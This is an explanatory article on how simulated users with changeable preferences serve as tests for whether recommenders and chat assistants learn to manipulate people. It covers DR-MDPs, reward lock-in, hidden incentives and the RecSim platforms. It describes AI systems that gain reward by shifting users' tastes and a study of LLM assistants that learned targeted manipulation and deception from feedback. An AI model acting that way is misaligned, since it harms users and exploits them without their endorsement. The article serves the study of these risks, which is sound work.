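# Simulated users with changing preferences as tests for manipulation by AI systems

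## How a test with simulated users works

Recommender systems select the videos, articles and products people see, and chat assistants answer a growing share of their questions. People's tastes and opinions change as they use these systems, partly because of what the systems show them. Many companies train the systems on engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, or on user ratings. Researchers have worried for some years that this training may reward a system for changing its users into people who click more, whether or not those users would welcome the change.

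Researchers study this problem with simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people. A simulated user responds to a system's actions and has a state, such as a set of tastes or beliefs, that those actions can change. Researchers have used simulators for longer to evaluate search engines and recommenders. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes the goal in that field as an agent that reproduces the actions a particular user might take when attempting a particular task with a particular system. In a test for manipulation, the simulated user's tastes or beliefs can also change, and researchers check whether the trained system has learned to exploit that.

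### The interaction loop

The system and the simulated user take turns. The system acts first, for instance by showing a slate, which is a short list of items. The user then responds, and a choice model gives the probability of each possible click, reply or rating based on the user's current preferences. Those preferences then change according to the preference dynamics, a rule that computes the next preferences from the current ones and from what the system showed or said. The system receives a reward, which usually depends on the response, and the cycle repeats with the user's updated preferences.

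Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a recommender environment in which the choice model has a simple mathematical form. Each item is a list of numbers *x*, and the user's preferences at step *t* are a list *u*ₜ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, written *x*ᵀ*u*ₜ, gives the value of the item to that user. The probability that the user picks item *x* is then proportional to

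(share of *x* in the slate) × exp(β · *x*ᵀ*u*ₜ)

where β sets how reliably the user goes for the most valuable item. With β near zero the choice is close to random. After choosing, the user drifts towards what the authors call more "convenient" preferences, by a rule they adapted from economics: a compromise between the tastes that the user expects future slates to satisfy and the tastes the user already has. The recommender never sees *u*ₜ. It has only the record of past slates and choices to go on.

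Other environments track more than users' tastes. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) lets a designer give each user a level of satisfaction and a time budget that can run down faster or slower depending on the quality of the items the user consumes.

With chat assistants, a language model can play the user. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the simulator's task as producing a participant's next utterance from the conversation so far and a description of that participant. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to supply the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user would give, then retrained the assistant on those ratings and repeated the process. The loop is the same as before, but no formula specifies the whole choice model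 or the preference dynamics. Much of both is implicit in the simulating model's replies, which makes them harder to inspect.

### Policies, rewards and horizons

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning methods look for a good policy by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The horizon is the number of steps whose reward counts in training. With a horizon of *H* steps, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₕ, where *r* is the reward at each step. Some researchers instead use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A myopic policy maximizes expected reward for the present step only, which corresponds to a horizon of one or a discount factor of zero.

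In this example, which uses invented numbers, a news feed shows a reader two kinds of story, local news and angry political commentary. The reader clicks on 40% of the local stories and, at first, 20% of the political ones. Each political story the feed shows raises the chance of a click on the next political story by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 80%. The chance of a click on a local story stays at 40%, and the reward is one point per click.

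A myopic policy always shows local news, because a local story gets 0.4 expected clicks and the first political story gets only 0.2. But six political stories in a row get 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.7 expected clicks, against 2.4 for six local ones. The two strategies tie at five stories, and over twenty the political feed gets 13.9 against 8. So once the horizon reaches six stories, the best policy starts with political stories that the reader mostly ignores, because they lead to more clicks later. A reward that counts clicks and a reader whose tastes respond to exposure are enough to produce this policy, even if no engineer intends it.

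A real taste might be easier to satisfy for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues mention in their 2022 paper that a platform may have more content for some preferences than for others, and that strong preferences may produce more engagement than weak ones.

Shortening the horizon solves the problem in the example, but not in general. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such problems as dynamic-reward Markov decision processes (DR-MDPs), in which the agent can change the person's reward function. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out, and it removes the incentive to influence the user when the reward comes only much later. But it also hides long-term harm. In the paper's example, clickbait earns a click now and erodes the user's trust later. A myopic policy chooses it every time, while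 a policy with a longer horizon learns to avoid it.

It is also hard to be sure that a learner is myopic, meaning that it cares only about immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a small game in which one action always pays half a point more at once but costs a full point on the next step. A myopic learner should always take that action. But in three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, settled on the patient action 80 to 90% of the time, even with its discount factor set to zero so that it valued only immediate reward. Because the algorithm tended to repeat its last action, the benefit of one patient choice usually arrived as it made another, and it credited the later choice. They saw similar failures when they added an outer training loop that periodically replaced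 the weakest learners with copies of the strongest.

### Influence, incentive and manipulation

Arguments about these tests often go wrong because influence, a manipulation incentive and manipulation get treated as one thing.

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences a person if their preferences evolve differently under it than they would have under inaction. By that definition, nearly every system in use influences people, often by design. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. They also point out that "doing nothing" has no agreed meaning for a recommender. It could mean showing random items, showing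 a feed in date order, using a competitor's product or having no platform at all.

A training setup has a manipulation incentive when changing the user in ways the user would not endorse earns more reward than leaving the user alone. The news feed above has an incentive to influence the reader as soon as its designers set the reward, the horizon and the rules for how the reader changes, before any training has taken place. A trained policy may or may not act on that incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick the behaviour up, and pursued if the learner actually does so. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive because of limited data or chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, similarly distinguish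 tampering that a recommender could learn from tampering that its finished policy exploits.

Manipulation involves more than reward. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues sorts existing definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and reports no consensus on how to combine or measure them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed aims, relies on covertness in its definition, which says that the system steers the user towards an objective hidden from that user. Covertness is hard to represent when the simulated user is just a list of tastes with no beliefs about the recommender, so tests of recommenders tend to use what the user would endorse instead.

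The judgment of whether a change in preferences is acceptable has to come from outside the reward calculation. If the angry commentary in the example were replaced with Italian lessons that the reader asked for, every number would stay the same, but few people would object to the feed. The 2023 paper suggests asking people directly, for instance how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Their answers express meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that any solution requires knowing them.

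The two answers can conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, and she ends up sincerely content with her diet. She then endorses what happened, though it would have horrified her at the start. Someone has to decide which of her judgments counts, because the simulation cannot determine that.

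### Why researchers simulate

The most basic reason to simulate users is that nobody can observe a real person's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos, so the platform's records of them are identical. Even a long record doesn't show why users' clicks changed. The system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. In a simulation, the designers specify the users' preferences, so they can calculate the preference shift, which is the difference between a user's preferences before and after interacting with a policy.

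Logged data are also limited because they record only how people responded to policies that a company has already deployed, while a test for manipulation may concern a policy that has never run. Ie and colleagues add that logs from systems built for immediate engagement are unlikely to contain the action sequences that a long-horizon policy would choose. Balog and Zhai note that online testing cannot cover a hypothetical system that real users have no access to, and that studies with human participants are costly and hard to reproduce. To run live experiments, outside researchers also need the platform's permission, which platforms seldom give when the findings could damage their reputation.

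There is also an ethical objection to experimenting on real people. To learn by experiment how far a policy would go in changing people, researchers would have to let it change them over long periods without their understanding what was happening. Milder experiments are possible. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures short-term shifts in belief and stresses that such probes must not do lasting harm. But reinforcement learning depends on trying out bad actions many times, which is a bad way to treat people.

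A designer can also switch off the simulation's preference dynamics, so that recommendations have no effect on later preferences, and repeat the same training. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits tampering if its policy differs anywhere from the one this second training produces. No experiment on people could provide this comparison.

### What a test must specify

Every test of this kind needs four things, and a reader who knows them can reconstruct most of what the result depends on.

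1. The user's state: which features of the simulated person can change, how they show up in behaviour through the choice model, and how much of this the system observes.
2. The update rule, or preference dynamics. In a conversation with a language model this may be no more than the effect of earlier messages on later replies.
3. The learner, including its reward, its horizon and any outer loop of selection or retraining. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning over the deep-learning version common in industry because the simple form provably converges towards the best policy, so that a failure to tamper would have meant something.
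4. The standard of judgement, which says which changes count as unwanted and compared with what.

A positive result then raises two separate questions. One is whether the incentive exists in the model and whether training finds it. Careful analysis can usually answer this, but a positive answer may be less significant than it sounds, because designers often put the opportunity there on purpose. Carroll and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that they chose their setup so that a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings need not share this property. Such an experiment can still show which learners find the opportunity and how much they gain from it.

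Running more simulations cannot show whether the simulated users resemble real people. Designers differ in how much resemblance they claim. Ie and colleagues say they are not trying to build a "perfect" simulator and do not expect anyone to deploy policies trained in theirs. Williams and colleagues say their simulated ratings do not represent users in general but are plausible for certain minorities, and that a system able to tell those users apart from everyone else needs only a minority to learn from. If they are right, a user model that misdescribes most people can still reveal a real danger, as long as the people it does describe exist.

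## Environments in which the agent can change the reward function

Researchers usually model an agent that learns from reward with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states *S* that the world can be in, a set of actions *A*, a transition rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R* that assigns a number to each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of *R* over *H* steps, and *R* never changes. This works for a game with a score, but if *R* represents what a person wants, keeping *R* fixed means assuming that the person's preferences stay the same.

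Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2024 paper on DR-MDPs. A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩:

- *S* is the set of external states, such as the items on a screen or the job someone holds.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything inside the person that affects how they would rate a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
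- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to external state *s*′ and cognitive state θ′. The preference dynamics are part of this rule.
- *R*_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The family of reward functions can represent how a person in one cognitive state would rate steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober person has views on what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk, and the same person may have different views when drunk. An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it can represent only one of these sets of views.

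Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method for learning rewards would return if someone ran it on that person now. A passing appetite or a bias can therefore count as a change in the reward function. They accept this because they doubt that any method could recover a single true reward function behind a person's changing answers. Preferences can also shift on a small scale, as raters label one example after another, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training AI systems from human ratings. The training method nevertheless treats the labels as independent.

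### When a person's selves disagree

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

*R*_θ(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*_θ(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … + *R*_θ(*s*_{H−1}, *a*_{H−1}, *s*_H)

where the same θ rates every step, whatever cognitive state the person is actually in at the time. Each θ therefore has its own best policies. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. Someone then has to decide whose ratings count. The formalism expresses that decision as a function *U* that scores a whole trajectory, meaning the full record of states, cognitive states and actions.

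The paper's main example has one external state and a user, Bob, with two possible cognitive states. At each step, a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which keeps him at or returns him to his original preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories has a reward of −100 under his original preferences and 100 once he believes. The rewards for doing nothing, 10 and −100, come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

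| Who rates the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

### Real-time reward

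One natural choice of *U* scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to optimizing it, because each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

Under this objective, if the agent converts Bob, original Bob gives the first step a reward of −100 and converted Bob gives every later step a reward of 100.

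| Horizon | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Over *H* steps, influencing Bob earns 100*H* − 200 and doing nothing earns 10*H*, so influence earns more from horizon 3 onwards, and each further step widens the gap by 90. If doing nothing earned 0, the two policies would tie at horizon 2 and influence would still earn more from horizon 3. Bob changes in a single step; if a user changed gradually, the break-even horizon would generally be longer.

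The total of 100 at horizon 3 differs from the total that either the original or the converted Bob would give the policy. Original Bob would rate three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and being left alone at 30, while converted Bob would rate them at 300 and −300. The real-time total uses original Bob's rating for the first step and converted Bob's ratings for the other two. Original Bob's objection counts for less as the horizon grows, because he still rates only one step.

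Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, deterministic problems in which the person has two cognitive states and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best long-run average without it, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change. Any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, so a lasting advantage per step eventually outweighs it.

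Influence remains optimal at long horizons only if its advantage lasts. In another of their constructions, the system loses 10 on each of two steps while it changes the person, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Doing nothing earns 1 on every step. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15, so tests run only at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the person.

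A defender of the real-time objective can reply that the system has done Bob good because, if the payoffs are right, converted Bob values the material at 100 a step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this reply relies on the contested assumptions that well-being adds up over time and that ratings by different selves are on the same scale. Their own comparison of objectives also makes the first assumption. They also consider whether original Bob could protect himself by rating his conversion so low that later rewards could not make up for it over any horizon. If he could, converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and each would keep changing his ratings to outweigh the other's, without end.

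They also give an example in which maximizing real-time reward goes against the preferences of both selves. In one cognitive state the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the other they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves therefore prefer inaction at every step. But over three steps, the policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person twice and then stops, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for inaction throughout. It moves the person to the state with the higher ratings, although a person in that state would have advised against it. This is harder to defend than the conversion of Bob, because here the two selves agree.

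### Initial reward and lock-in

The obvious fix is to rate everything by the person's starting preferences. A system then gains nothing by making the user easier to please, because the changed user's ratings never count. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective. They note that it can be equivalent to a common approach to alignment, in which developers first learn a model of what people want and then train a system to maximise that fixed model's score.

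The objective works if Bob starts with his original preferences. Three steps of inaction score 30 and three steps of influence score −300, so the system leaves him alone. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, influence scores 300 and inaction scores −300, so the system keeps showing them to him. If he then loses his belief by chance, he would rate another conspiracy theory at −100, but the objective still scores it at 100, so the best policy is to convert him back.

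Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in one state may confirm that they want to stay there. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues had distinguished systems with no incentive to change people's preferences from systems with an incentive to preserve them. They thought the first kind was often preferable, since people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

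Scoring a system by a person's initial ratings can even lead it to change that person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet he would come to hate it. A policy that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then rate each step −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of satisfying his original ambition, and does not help the assistant achieve it.

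### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of this kind on a few small examples. The table gives the best policies for Bob and for Derek. Where several policies tied, the researchers listed the one that seemed least desirable.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence, beyond horizon 2 | Do nothing |
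| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Depends on his starting state | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the policy must leave preferences to evolve as they would without the system | Do nothing | Do nothing |
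| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Leave original Bob alone, keep influencing converted Bob | Influence |
| Privileged reward | Those of one θ that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All reachable θ, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues concluded that every objective either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction. Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. Even at horizon 1, converting Bob scores 100, because only the Bob who exists afterwards rates the step. They see a resemblance to training chatbots on human ratings, where people rate a reply after reading it, so a system may gain from persuading the rater. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws similar comparisons, in which methods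 that learn from demonstrations favour a person's early preferences, training on human ratings favours later ones, and recommenders favour immediate engagement. These matches are loose, since Carroll and colleagues list chatbot training under both final and myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, first keeps only "unambiguously desirable" policies, those whose expected total reward is at least as high as inaction's under every reachable θ. Among these it picks a policy that no other beats under one θ without doing worse under another. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because original Bob rates it above every other policy. The method permits influence when the selves agree that it helps. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each possible Taylor prefers their own career, but they all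 rate staying stuck as worst, so the system may push Taylor towards either one.

These examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often a deployed system would meet such a case. The ratings of "desirable" and "undesirable" behaviour are also the researchers' own, as they acknowledge. The examples make the designer's task easier by assuming knowledge of every θ and how each leads to the next, which a designer working with real people would not have.

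### Why adding θ to the state does not help

Someone trained in reinforcement learning might object that none of this needs a new formalism. An MDP's state can contain anything, so a designer could add θ to it and write one reward function *R*(*s*, θ, *a*, *s*′, θ′), which would treat Bob's beliefs like any other fact about the world.

Carroll and colleagues answer that this leaves the designer with the same decision. At the step when Bob converts, his cognitive state is θ before the action and θ′ after it, and he would rate the action differently in each. Using the rating of the Bob who is present at each step gives the real-time objective, with all its problems. If the designer doesn't choose, the problem is still underspecified. They also prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any chosen *U*. The state records the whole history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals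 *U* of the trajectory. Since an MDP can represent any choice of whose ratings count, the formalism doesn't determine which choice to make.

Diana's example is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. But any objective computed only from the structure of the problem must treat the two cases alike. Maximising real-time reward leads the agent to influence both people if the horizon is long enough, and maximising initial reward leads it to leave both alone.

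One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, perhaps that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness. They reply that eliciting every morally relevant fact from people would be very hard in practice, and that methods for learning rewards could plausibly assign similar rewards to both cases. A designer could add a variable for whether what the system shows is true, but choosing that variable and its weight requires the kind of judgement that the formalism was meant to replace.

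### Corrupt rewards and hidden incentives

Two older lines of work avoid this difficulty by assuming that the right answer already exists. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced the corrupt-reward MDP, in which the agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one. For instance, a faulty sensor might report the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is small, and the agent would then seek out that state. Everitt and colleagues found that standard methods do poorly in such problems, even under strong simplifying assumptions and when the methods try to compensate for the corruption. Richer data, such as evidence about goals drawn from a person's behaviour, sometimes removes systematic errors completely. Making the agent choose partly at random limits the damage under some assumptions, because the agent no longer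 optimises the faulty signal so hard. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) showed that an algorithm can detect the corrupt states if the corruption is "spiky" enough, and tested the algorithm in two small gridworlds.

Bob's problem becomes a corrupt-reward problem if the designer declares converted Bob's ratings corrupt. Original Bob's ratings then give the true reward, and the system should leave him alone. This conclusion depends entirely on the designer's declaration. The same declaration about energised Diana would stop the trainer from ever nudging her, and her ratings can't be used to determine whether it is correct. Better sensors and more data help when a true reward exists and the agent has misread it, but they don't solve the problem in a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP, which remains even if the agent reads every rating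 perfectly.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner detects that it can change its own future data. They built environments small enough that a learner that detected the incentive to do so would almost certainly act on it. They called these environments "unit tests", after the checks that programmers run on pieces of code. The reward function stays fixed in these tests, and the designers decide in advance which way of improving performance counts as cheating.

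In one supervised-learning test, a system predicts two random numbers at every step and is penalized for its squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next step, and the system can predict it perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes an expected error equal to the first number's variance on the next step. This lowers the total expected error whenever that variance exceeds 0.25. An honest forecaster would never do this, because it requires deliberately making a worse forecast to make a later number easier to predict.

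Their reinforcement-learning test is the game with the patient and impatient actions, in which Q-learning sometimes failed. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its previous self. Each impatient action lowers the total reward by half a point, so a myopic learner that starts choosing the patient action has responded to an incentive that the designers meant to hide from it.

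Apart from Q-learning, ordinary learning algorithms passed these tests, but they could fail badly once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that selects among learners. The outer loop compared learners over many steps, so it favoured those that happened to have made their own future easier, even though the reward and loss were unchanged. This mattered to people who relied on myopic training to keep systems from influencing users, because an apparently routine change to the training procedure could undo that protection.

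They proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment so that none stays long enough to benefit from what it has changed. This worked in the unit tests. They then built a simulated news recommender in which recommendations change both the users' interests and who stays on the platform. The second effect matters because a recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's preferences, and a DR-MDP with a single person does not capture this. In this simulation, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and context swapping did not work well.

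## Software platforms that simulate recommender users over time

Several research groups have released general platforms for simulating recommender users. A researcher picks or writes the parts of the simulated user and connects a learning algorithm. The builders mostly wanted to develop and compare recommenders, so the platforms vary in how well they suit tests for manipulation. Such a test needs simulated preferences that recommendations can change, access to their true values, and a record of how they develop under a comparison policy, such as random recommendations.

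### The parts of a platform

RecSim, which Google researchers released in 2019, divides the simulation into separate components. Ie and colleagues write *z*ₜ for the user's state at step *t*, *A*ₜ for the slate of recommended items and *c*ₜ for the user's choice.

- The item model generates items with features such as topic, length and quality. The designer decides which features the recommender and the user can see.
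- The user model draws users from a starting distribution and keeps track of each one's state.
- The choice model, *p*(*c*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each choice.
- The transition model, *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ, *c*ₜ), gives the next state. If the state includes tastes, this component contains the preference dynamics.
- The observation model, *p*(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ), determines what the recommender learns about the state.

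At each step, the simulator gives the recommender a set of candidate items and only the observable part of the user's state. The choice model receives the full state, which the researcher running the simulation can also read.

A researcher can replace one component without changing the others. RecSim allows a "vacuous" transition model, under which the user never changes. This provides the control run that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define tampering. RecSim also includes a recommender that shows random slates. Researchers can train a recommender on users who follow one choice model and evaluate it on users who follow another.

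RecSim connects to learning algorithms through OpenAI Gym, a standard interface in which the algorithm sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. The designer has to write the reward function, which Ie and colleagues expect to depend on the user's responses, so it normally doesn't account for what the user would endorse.

### Chocolate and kale

RecSim's best-known environment comes from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019). "Chocolate" items, such as clickbait, get a lot of engagement immediately but reduce it in the long run, while "kale" items get less engagement at first but make users more satisfied. The equations below follow RecSim's tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019), which gives each item a "kaleness" *k* between 0 (pure chocolate) and 1 (pure kale).

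First, the user picks an item from the slate with probability proportional to exp(1 − *k*). Given one pure chocolate item and one pure kale item, the user picks the chocolate about 73% of the time.

The choice then changes a running total, the user's net kale exposure *n*:

*n*ₜ₊₁ = β*n*ₜ + 2(*k* − ½) + noise

Pure kale adds 1 and pure chocolate subtracts 1. The factor β, which is below 1, makes older items count for less. Satisfaction *s* is an S-shaped function of this total that stays between 0 and 1:

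*s*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ*n*ₜ))

where τ sets how sensitive the user is to exposure.

Finally, engagement increases with satisfaction (*s*). In the 2019 paper, expected engagement is *s* × μ, where μ is a fixed average for the type of item and is higher for chocolate. The tutorial instead draws viewing time from a log-normal distribution, and its code multiplies the distribution's location parameter by *s*.

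Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.9, τ is 0.25 and a fully satisfied user watches chocolate for 10 minutes and kale for 5. A user who starts with *n* = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so they would watch a first chocolate item for 5 minutes or a first kale item for 2.5. If there is no noise and the recommender shows only chocolate or only kale, total watch time is higher with chocolate for the first eight items and with kale from the ninth onwards. After twenty items, the totals are about 78 minutes for kale and 43 for chocolate.

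Mladenov and colleagues found that kale is the better recommendation when a user's satisfaction is low, and chocolate is better when it is above a certain level. A good policy therefore builds up satisfaction first, then uses some of it by showing chocolate.

The tutorial's printed code does not match its equations. The code reverses the effect of kaleness on exposure and engagement but not on choice, so users are most likely to pick the items that raise their satisfaction. With slates of several items, this removes much of the conflict that the environment is meant to create.

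The environment is a useful test of whether a learner can plan, but a poor test of manipulation. Satisfaction is the only part of the user that changes, and it affects how long the user watches but not which item the user picks. A dissatisfied user is therefore as likely to pick chocolate as a satisfied one. If engagement stands in for the user's own rating, it is also clear what the user would endorse. Chocolate scores higher than kale at any fixed level of satisfaction, so every version of the user would endorse an endless supply of it. The environment has no separate measure of what the user wants that could contradict this.

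Mladenov and colleagues also found that learning algorithms can miss slow effects like these. The long-run values of chocolate and kale differ only slightly at any level of satisfaction. When they added noise to the satisfaction signal, the values learned in ten runs of Q-learning hardly differed except at the highest levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. Making the recommender repeat each action for several steps helped. Calculating the best policy directly is therefore worthwhile when the model is small enough.

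### Interests that move with exposure

Other RecSim environments treat tastes differently. In one, each user has a fixed set of interests, which the recommender has to discover. In another, built to test the recommendation of whole slates, interests shift with exposure. A user's interest in a topic, *I*, runs from −1 to 1, and one version of the rule nudges it at random after the user consumes an item on that topic. The size of the nudge is

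*y* × |*I*| × (1 − |*I*|)

where *y* is a constant between 0 and 1. Interests near zero or near either extreme hardly move, and an interest of exactly zero never does. A recommender can therefore strengthen or weaken an interest that the user already has, but it cannot create one.

In the slate environment, some topics have higher average quality than others, and low-quality items use up the user's time budget faster. Ie and colleagues report that users may start out interested in low-quality topics, and that their interests shift to better ones if the recommender learns which topics have more long-term value. Planning ahead this way significantly increased total engagement. The environment therefore rewards changing users' preferences, and the researchers counted doing so as a success. As with the Italian lessons in the news-feed example, whether it is a success depends on what "quality"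 stands for, not on the mathematics.

RecSim NG, the successor platform, makes such dynamics easier to write and vary. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, illustrate it with a user whose interests are a list of numbers *S*. Each item has a matching list *F* and a quality *q* between −1 and 1 that the user discovers only after choosing it. Users are more likely to choose items close to their interests, and afterwards

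*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + λ*q*(*F* − *S*ₜ₋₁) + noise

With λ at 0.1, an item of quality 1 closes a tenth of the gap between the user's interests and the item, while an item of quality −1 widens it by a tenth. The user in this example must choose something from every slate, so a recommender could fill its slates with high-quality items on one topic and close about 65% of the gap in ten steps, ignoring noise.

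The larger change is that RecSim NG is a probabilistic program. RecSim can only generate simulated histories, whereas RecSim NG can also calculate how probable a given history is under the model. Researchers can then adjust the model's parameters to make the observed histories as probable as possible, and can estimate quantities missing from the data, such as users' interests. *RecSim NG* demonstrates this on simulated users with fixed interests and changing satisfaction. An algorithm that saw the users' choices and satisfaction recovered the interests and sensitivity parameters that had generated the data. Because RecSim NG generated the data with the same type of model that the algorithm was fitting, this shows that the method can find the right parameters if the model is correct. Researchers can examine whether real users follow such a model only with data from people, as in *Minimizing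 Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), a study of YouTube Music built on RecSim NG.

RecSim NG can also simulate the people who supply the content. In one of its examples, users have fixed interests and providers make more items when their earlier items attract engagement. A recommender that always shows each user the closest matches tends to make popular providers more popular, while the others make fewer items. Moderately boosting neglected providers raised average total user utility from 130.77 to 161.34 over 300 periods. A recommender can therefore greatly change what users consume by changing which items are available, even if their tastes stay the same. A tester who looked only at clicks could mistake this for a change in preferences.

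### RecoGym and RecLab

RecoGym, which Rohde and colleagues released in 2018, simulates people who browse a shop and occasionally see recommendations or advertisements. A designer can configure how users respond but, according to the papers on both RecSim platforms, not how a user's state changes. RecoGym suits research on learning which advertisement works, but without modification it cannot show whether a recommender would change its users.

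RecLab can simulate users with fixed or changing preferences. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, compared eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In the topics-dynamic environment, each user has a preference for each of *K* topics and rates an item by their preference for its topic, plus noise. When the recommender shows an item on topic *k*, the user's preference for *k* rises by a constant *a* and their preference for every other topic falls by *a*/(*K* − 1), within fixed limits.

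The environment models boredom separately. If the user has seen a topic at least τ times in the last *m* steps, the rating falls by a penalty λ until the topic becomes less frequent. Boredom does not change π. Many simulators include only this kind of temporary change. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), for instance, repetition temporarily lowers the reward from an option whose base reward never changes. A recommender that learns to space out its recommendations for such users is adapting to them and cannot alter their tastes, which are fixed.

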